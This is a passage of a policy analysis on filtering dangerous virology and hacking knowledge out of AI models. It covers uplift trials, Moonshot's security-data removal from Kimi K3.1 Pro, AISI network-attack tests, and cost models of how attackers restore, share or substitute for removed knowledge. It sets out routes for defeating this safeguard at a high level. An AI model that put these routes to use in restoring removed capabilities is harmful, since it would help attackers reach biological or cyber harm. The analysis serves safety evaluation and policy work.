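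Nobody has yet published a trial of how much AI helps experts in a laboratory. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial with 153 novices, explains some of the reasons in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Expert teams are harder to recruit than novices. Success is also harder to define for original research than for an established procedure, and the work needs closer oversight because it could produce dangerous knowledge. Righetti thinks researchers should start testing designs for these trials now.

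### What forecasters made of the laboratory trial

Trial results don't directly give the chance of an attack, so the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to estimate how the two are related. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Before seeing the laboratory trial's results, the median respondent expected 12 percent of novices to complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27 percent to do so with models. The virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30 and 40 percent.

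Respondents also estimated the chance that people would cause a major outbreak in 2028, deliberately or by accident. A major outbreak meant at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3 percent before they learned the results and 0.2 percent afterwards.

Survey respondents then estimated the risk of a major outbreak given the results of hypothetical future trials. The median estimate was 0.7 percent if 25 percent of novices succeeded with models and 5 percent without, a fivefold uplift. That is roughly double the 0.3 percent they gave for a trial in which only 5 percent succeeded with models. If half of the novices succeeded with models, the estimate was 1.3 percent.

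These forecasts allow a rough estimate of the value of removal. If a future model produced the fivefold uplift and removal eliminated all of it, the annual chance of a major outbreak would fall by 0.4 percentage points. For an outbreak that killed 100,000 people, removal would save an expected 400 lives a year. If only half of the uplift came from the removed knowledge, and half of the attackers recovered it, removal would save about 100 lives a year.

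Even the smaller figure would justify a cheap filter, but it probably overstates the effect of novices' laboratory skills. Respondents may have taken a fivefold uplift as a sign that AI had also become more dangerous in many other ways, and removing virology from one model would not reverse those. The middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.005 to 1 percent in the first survey, though the range was much narrower in the second.

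Most respondents didn't expect such a large uplift soon. Their median forecast for the group with models was 7 percent for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11 percent for one in 2030. They made these forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues showed that newer models no longer made several of the mistakes that held participants back.

### A filtered model against its unfiltered twin

None of these trials measures the value of stored knowledge directly, because none includes a filtered model. No published study compares people using a filtered model with people using an otherwise identical model that kept the knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* compared such models, but tested them without human users.

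Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two available products that share the same underlying model. Fable has stronger safeguards for biology and cybersecurity than Mythos, but both have the same knowledge. A trial comparing them would therefore measure the effect of the safeguards, not the effect of removing knowledge.

A suitable trial would need at least three groups: one with only the internet, one with the internet and the filtered model, and one with the internet and the complete model. Both models would need web access and no refusals, because the trial should measure what stored knowledge adds when a model can look things up. The difference in success between the two groups with models would be the most that removal could prevent. A fourth group could use a filtered model that an engineer had retrained, to show how much of the lost help returns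 when retraining restores the model's test scores.

A trial of filtering would need two models that are equally good at everything except the filtered subject, and both would have to be good enough to help. The models from *Deep Ignorance* are available, but they are small and weak for their size. Both might be useless in a laboratory, and the trial would then wrongly suggest that filtering makes no difference. Training two large models just for a trial would be very expensive. The modular method that Roland and colleagues tested could avoid this, because a single training run produces both versions, but someone would first have to show that it works in much larger models.

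Choosing what knowledge to remove is also difficult. A safe laboratory task may not need the dangerous knowledge a developer would normally remove, in which case both models would do equally well. The researchers could instead remove a harmless subject that is just as specialised, such as the biology of one group of crop diseases, and set tasks that depend on it.

Unlike ordinary uplift trials, this design could keep participants from knowing which group they are in. Zhang and colleagues point out that there is no placebo for a language model, so participants always know whether they have one. If both groups used versions of the same model, the filtered version would serve as the placebo. Some participants might guess their version from the quality of its answers, so the researchers should ask them at the end which one they think they used.

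The trial should include both novices and trained biologists, and analyse them separately. It should also break the work into parts that everyone can attempt, as Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend, so that an early failure doesn't prevent someone from trying the rest. This makes differences easier to detect. By the usual statistical standards, a trial needs about 430 people in each group to distinguish a 5 percent success rate from 10 percent, but only about 95 to distinguish 40 percent from 60. It would also help to record people's time and mistakes, because removing knowledge is supposed to slow people down even when it doesn't stop them.

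The cost is modest by the standards of AI companies. Righetti says the trial with 153 novices cost $1.9 million, or about $12,000 a person. Most of the costs are fixed, according to Righetti, and adding another model is straightforward. A trial with 300 people would cost about $3.7 million if costs rose in proportion, but probably less. Finding people to run it may be harder than paying for it, since the original took a team of four more than a year.

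Researchers could run a cheaper experiment first. Participants in the 2025 trial asked models thousands of questions, many of them badly worded, as a real novice's would be. Researchers could put the questions that depend on specialist knowledge to a filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered one, give both web access, and have biologists grade the advice without knowing which model wrote it. If the biologists rated the two about equally, researchers would have little reason to expect a difference in the laboratory. If the filtered model gave much worse advice, the full trial would be worth its cost.

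## Who pays the cost and how long it lasts

The recovery experiments put a price on one attacker restoring one model on one day. A real attacker can also wait for somebody else to do the work, or switch to a different model. Let R(t) be the cost of restoring the knowledge yourself at time t after a release, S(t) the cost of finding and running a copy that someone else restored, and M(t) the cost of switching to an equally capable model that never lost the knowledge. An attacker who wants the knowledge pays

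min(R(t), S(t), M(t))

S is infinite until somebody shares a copy, and M is infinite until a substitute exists.

Suppose that restoring a large model costs $50,000 and that this price halves every year. After four months the price has fallen to about $40,000. Somebody then shares a restored copy, and the barrier drops to the $500 worth of effort it takes to find and set up that copy. Two months later the barrier disappears, because another developer releases an equally good model with the knowledge intact. Falling processor prices hardly matter in this example. Making restoration ten times more expensive would not help either, unless the higher cost also deterred the person who shared the copy.

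### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best-documented case of a developer removing knowledge from a leading open-weight model. Moonshot noticed that the model got better at finding and exploiting software flaws as the company expanded its later training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced this to security material in the mid-training data (text used between pretraining and fine-tuning) and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

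Moonshot's internal test uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model gets the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts at each task to make the target run code the attacker chose. The released model scored 81.0 percent on these tests, and the version with no knowledge removed scored 90.5 percent.

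*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, scored 33.3 percent. Later training would have raised the score by 57.2 points without the removal and still raised it by 47.7 points with it, so removal prevented only about a sixth of the gain. The rest presumably came from better general programming ability, since a security flaw is a kind of programming mistake. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more post-training, so it probably still has whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. Virology is easier to separate from a model's other abilities, so the result for hacking shouldn't be read as a forecast for biology.

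The scores over three attempts can be roughly converted into effort. If all tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the unfiltered version would succeed in 54 percent of single attempts and the released one in 43 percent. With the released version, an attacker would need about 2.4 attempts per success instead of 1.8, or 28 percent more. But real tasks differ in difficulty, and the released version may never succeed at some of them, so an attacker who needs one particular exploit could be stopped altogether.

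### A release rule tied to the frontier

Moonshot says it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (quoted by Baptista). It says K3.1 Pro is weaker at hacking than closed models released at least three months earlier. It also says that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review, and that capability should spread gradually.

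Other developers could easily adopt this rule, and outsiders can check whether a company has followed it. But it limits how soon a capability reaches the public, not how dangerous that capability is. As closed models get better at hacking, the rule lets open models improve too. It also doesn't account for the classifiers and account bans that restrict use of the closed models but not of a downloaded one. An open release can therefore give many more people an ability even if the model is no more capable than the closed ones.

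### Tests since the weights came out

Moonshot published the weights on November 4. In the main test since then, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had both models attack three simulated company networks. AISI switched off the safeguards on Mythos 5, a closed model from June 2026, and ran Kimi as Moonshot serves it to customers. Faisal (2026) reports the results in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*.

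| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Small company with baseline security, attacker starts inside | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Harder version, attacker starts outside with no password | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, with no known way in | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Kimi refused none of the tasks. The numbers are too small to rule out a modest difference between the models, and the networks had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Still, the results fit Moonshot's claim about its position. Kimi was released about four and a half months after Mythos 5. It is clearly not at the frontier, because two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

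Each successful Kimi run cost about $42. If failed runs cost the same, one success cost about $140 on the easiest network and $420 on the next, including the failed runs. Even if the 28 percent from Moonshot's test carried over to these networks, removal would account for only about $30 of the $140.

AISI tested neither the version without the removal nor a fine-tuned copy, so its results can't show how much the removal helped or how long it would last under attack. Nobody has yet published an attempt to recover the missing 9.5 points. Doing so would take a lot of hardware and security tasks like those Moonshot removed. Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the weights alone would fill the memory of 35 H100 processors, and training needs much more. An attacker could rent the machines, but for a gain this small it would usually be cheaper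 to run the released model again on the same task.

### Another model will often do

An attacker doesn't have to use K3.1 Pro. Moonshot reports that the rival open model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent on the same exploit test. An attacker who wanted the highest-scoring open model therefore lost 4.8 points because of the removal, rather than 9.5.

Which of the two open models, K3.1 Pro or DeepSeek's, ranks higher depends on the test. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports results from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. On the firm's combined cybersecurity index, K3.1 Pro scored 64 percent and the October version of DeepSeek's model scored 57, while K3 had scored 41. K3.1 Pro was ahead by this measure even after Moonshot had removed the security data, so an attacker who switched to DeepSeek's model would have been worse off.

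Most published figures on substitutes measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 separate tasks, and the seven-month figure from a simulated network, which also requires a model to keep a plan going over many steps. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a similar lag for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The gap is smaller in general ability. The research organisation Epoch AI puts it at four months on average since January 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates 64 days for K3.1 Pro on the day its weights came out and 175 days for Amazon's Ergo.

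For an attacker who needs open weights, the gap between one open developer and the next is the more useful figure. Raschka puts the leading Chinese and American open-weight models about three months apart in general ability. If the leading developer removed a subject perfectly and its closest rival did not, the rival might release an equally capable model with that knowledge about three months later.

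The wait for a substitute model could be shorter if there are several rival developers. Suppose each of k developers releases an adequate substitute at random times, once every six months on average. The average wait for the first one is then 6/k months, or six weeks with four developers. If two of the four also remove the knowledge, the wait rises to three months, and if three do, it rises to six. Each developer that joins adds more time than the one before, which is a reason for companies to agree on removal.

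Governments could push companies in that direction. Baptista reports that in October 2026 China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities. The draft was still open for comment, and it isn't clear how it would apply to a general-purpose model that is good at both.

The substitute may not need to be as capable as the model it replaces. In biology, an attacker could ask an older unfiltered model for the facts and paste its answers into a newer filtered model that reasons better. The lag figures don't account for this, and they cover biology only as a small part of general ability.

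### Sharing a restored copy

Sharing models with restored knowledge could also abruptly reduce the effort attackers need. The thousands of modified open-weight models that Casper and colleagues describe show that people are willing to modify models and share them. But those modifications disabled safeguards, mostly refusals, which doesn't restore filtered knowledge. There is no comparable count of models with restored knowledge, and no good estimate of how quickly the first one tends to appear.

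The apparent scarcity of published models with restored knowledge isn't very reassuring, because few popular models have lacked knowledge that many people wanted. The motive to restore knowledge also varies by subject. Refusals irritate ordinary users, while a gap in virology bothers almost nobody outside the field. Legitimate demand for hacking knowledge is much stronger. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* mentions Antares, a set of open-weight models that Cisco released for finding vulnerabilities in code. If a security company retrained a filtered model for defensive work and published the result, attackers could download it too.

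A higher restoration cost may therefore matter mainly because it leaves fewer people who could share a copy. If 500 people are able to restore a model and each has a 1 percent chance of doing so and publishing it within a year, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99 percent

With 20 such people, it is 18 percent. Once someone publishes a copy, the recovery share r can approach 1 even among people who have never trained a model. Judging from these invented numbers, a barrier probably needs to exclude nearly everyone who might publish, not just most of the people who might attack.

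Defenders of knowledge removal reply that sharing takes time and leaves a trail. A website can take down an upload and may know who posted it, but a takedown doesn't reach copies people have already downloaded. The reply is reasonable when the uploader is careless and uses a public site, but there is no data on how often tracing works.

Anyone can claim to have restored a model's virology knowledge, and a novice buyer has no way to check. Experiments on models with knowledge removed provide weak evidence for this problem, since the test answers they recovered often came with reasoning that didn't support those answers. Downloading a model from a stranger is also risky. The standard loading instructions for K3.1 Pro let the user's computer run code supplied with the model, so an altered copy could include code planted by a criminal or the police. Nobody has tested how much these risks discourage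 people.

The reply fails for hacking because a buyer can run an exploit to see whether it works, without relying on the seller's word. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six releases of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each.

### Agents that can run the training

Coding agents lower R for people who don't know how to train a model. O'Brien's experience with Claude agents is one example, though O'Brien already knew how to train one. It is harder to say whether agents can replace that skill for a beginner, and the 2026 evidence is mostly indirect.

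Moonshot's launch post describes K3.1 Pro building a simulator of a walking human and the software to train and evaluate its controller. Over 167 rounds, the model studied the results, diagnosed problems and changed the training. When adjusting the reward failed to improve the arm movements, it examined the simulator's behavior instead. The simulated human went from collapsing within seconds to walking for 11.2 seconds.

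A company gave an example of an agent training a walking controller. Restoring the knowledge filtered out of a language model involves much of the same work: setting up a training run, reading the results, finding out what went wrong and trying again. But the company chose the example, so it doesn't show how often agents succeed, and the agent didn't have to train a language model or find rare scientific text.

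Independent tests also found large improvements. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on practical command-line tasks, Artificial Analysis measured a rise from 13 percent for K3 to 67 percent for K3.1 Pro. The security company Irregular had already found, in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, that K3 was much better than an earlier open model at long attacks. K3 kept track of what it had done, read tool output correctly and recovered from failed approaches more consistently. A beginner whose training run keeps crashing would need help that draws on the same abilities.

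An open-weight model that is a good enough coding agent could help users restore the knowledge its developer removed. Moonshot, for example, removed security data but deliberately kept general coding ability, which users need to retrain a model.

Agents probably reduce the one-time work of setting up a training run more than the work of gathering the text. They can search for papers, download them and clean them up, but a beginner can't tell whether the agent has chosen the right ones. In some fields the agent may not be able to tell either, particularly if it lacks the same knowledge as the filtered model. The evidence supports the critics' claim that agents can do much of the programming. It doesn't yet show that a beginner with an agent can restore a filtered model, because nobody tried to do that in these tests.

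### Falling prices

Using an open-weight model for hacking is already cheap. AISI's July comparison measured the cost of tasks that both models in a pair could solve every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, a 45-fold difference between models released about five months apart. These figures overstate how much cheaper a difficult operation became, because they are based on advertised prices and easy tasks, and DeepSeek's model did worse on the long simulated attack. Moonshot now charges a third less for K3.1 Pro than for the much weaker K3.

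When better models make the rest of an attack cheaper, the attacker has more money left for retraining, even if retraining costs as much as before. Suppose an attacker has $30,000, restoring the removed knowledge costs $2,000, and the rest of the attack costs $29,000. The attacker is $1,000 short. If better models cut the other costs to $10,000, the attacker can easily afford the $2,000. Removing knowledge can therefore stop being an effective barrier even if restoring it gets no cheaper, and a developer who tests only the cost of restoration would miss this.

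### What a few months can buy

The defenders' reply about delay has more evidence behind it than their others, nearly all of it from computer security. AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare, and its tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro suggest that preparation can work. The model got through a network with baseline protections in three of ten attempts but never got into Zero Energy, which had stronger controls and no planted route in. A company that had used the preceding months to reach the higher standard would have been much safer from this model.

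The best closed models can already break into Zero Energy, and AISI expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027, so it might not stay safe for long. Many organisations will also be slow to act. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, argues that open models help close that gap, and his company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Both can be right, since Hugging Face has many more people who can use a new model than most hospitals do.

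Some weaknesses also recur however long defenders have had to prepare. The Firefox attacks exploited the time between the publication of a security fix in the browser's code and its arrival on users' computers. GLM-5.3 read the fix and worked out how to attack everyone who didn't have it yet. Every new fix creates another such gap, so defenders can't solve the problem by delaying attackers once. They need to deliver updates faster from then on, and a few months' delay would mainly help them reorganise to do that.

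The harm that follows a capable model's public release shows how much a delay might postpone. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in autumn 2026 that little had visibly changed more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. Lambert thought that even an accidental open release of Claude Mythos in April would have been more or less fine. A wave of critical vulnerabilities followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) mostly keeps the earlier view but is more nervous, and admits that "fine" may be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent adjustment. Lambert also notes that a working browser exploit is only one stage of an attack, because the attacker still has to get people to visit a malicious website.

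A month without a visible disaster is weak evidence, because successful intruders often stay hidden and criminals need time to adopt new tools, though it does count against the most alarming predictions. If the harm from an open release is modest, the benefit of delaying it is modest too, so Lambert's argument doesn't particularly favour removal.

Nearly all of the delay in these examples would have happened without removal, because the developers of open-weight models are already several months behind those of closed ones. Moonshot's own figures allow a rough estimate of the delay that removal added. Without removal, the exploit score would have risen by 57.2 points in the roughly three months between K3 and K3.1 Pro. Removal lowered the score by 9.5 points, which is about two weeks of progress at that pace. The last points on a test are usually harder to gain, and measuring progress by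 the odds of success instead gives between three and four weeks. In that time, a hospital could install an urgent update but couldn't rebuild its network. The estimate comes from one company and one test, in a field where knowledge is especially hard to separate from general skill.
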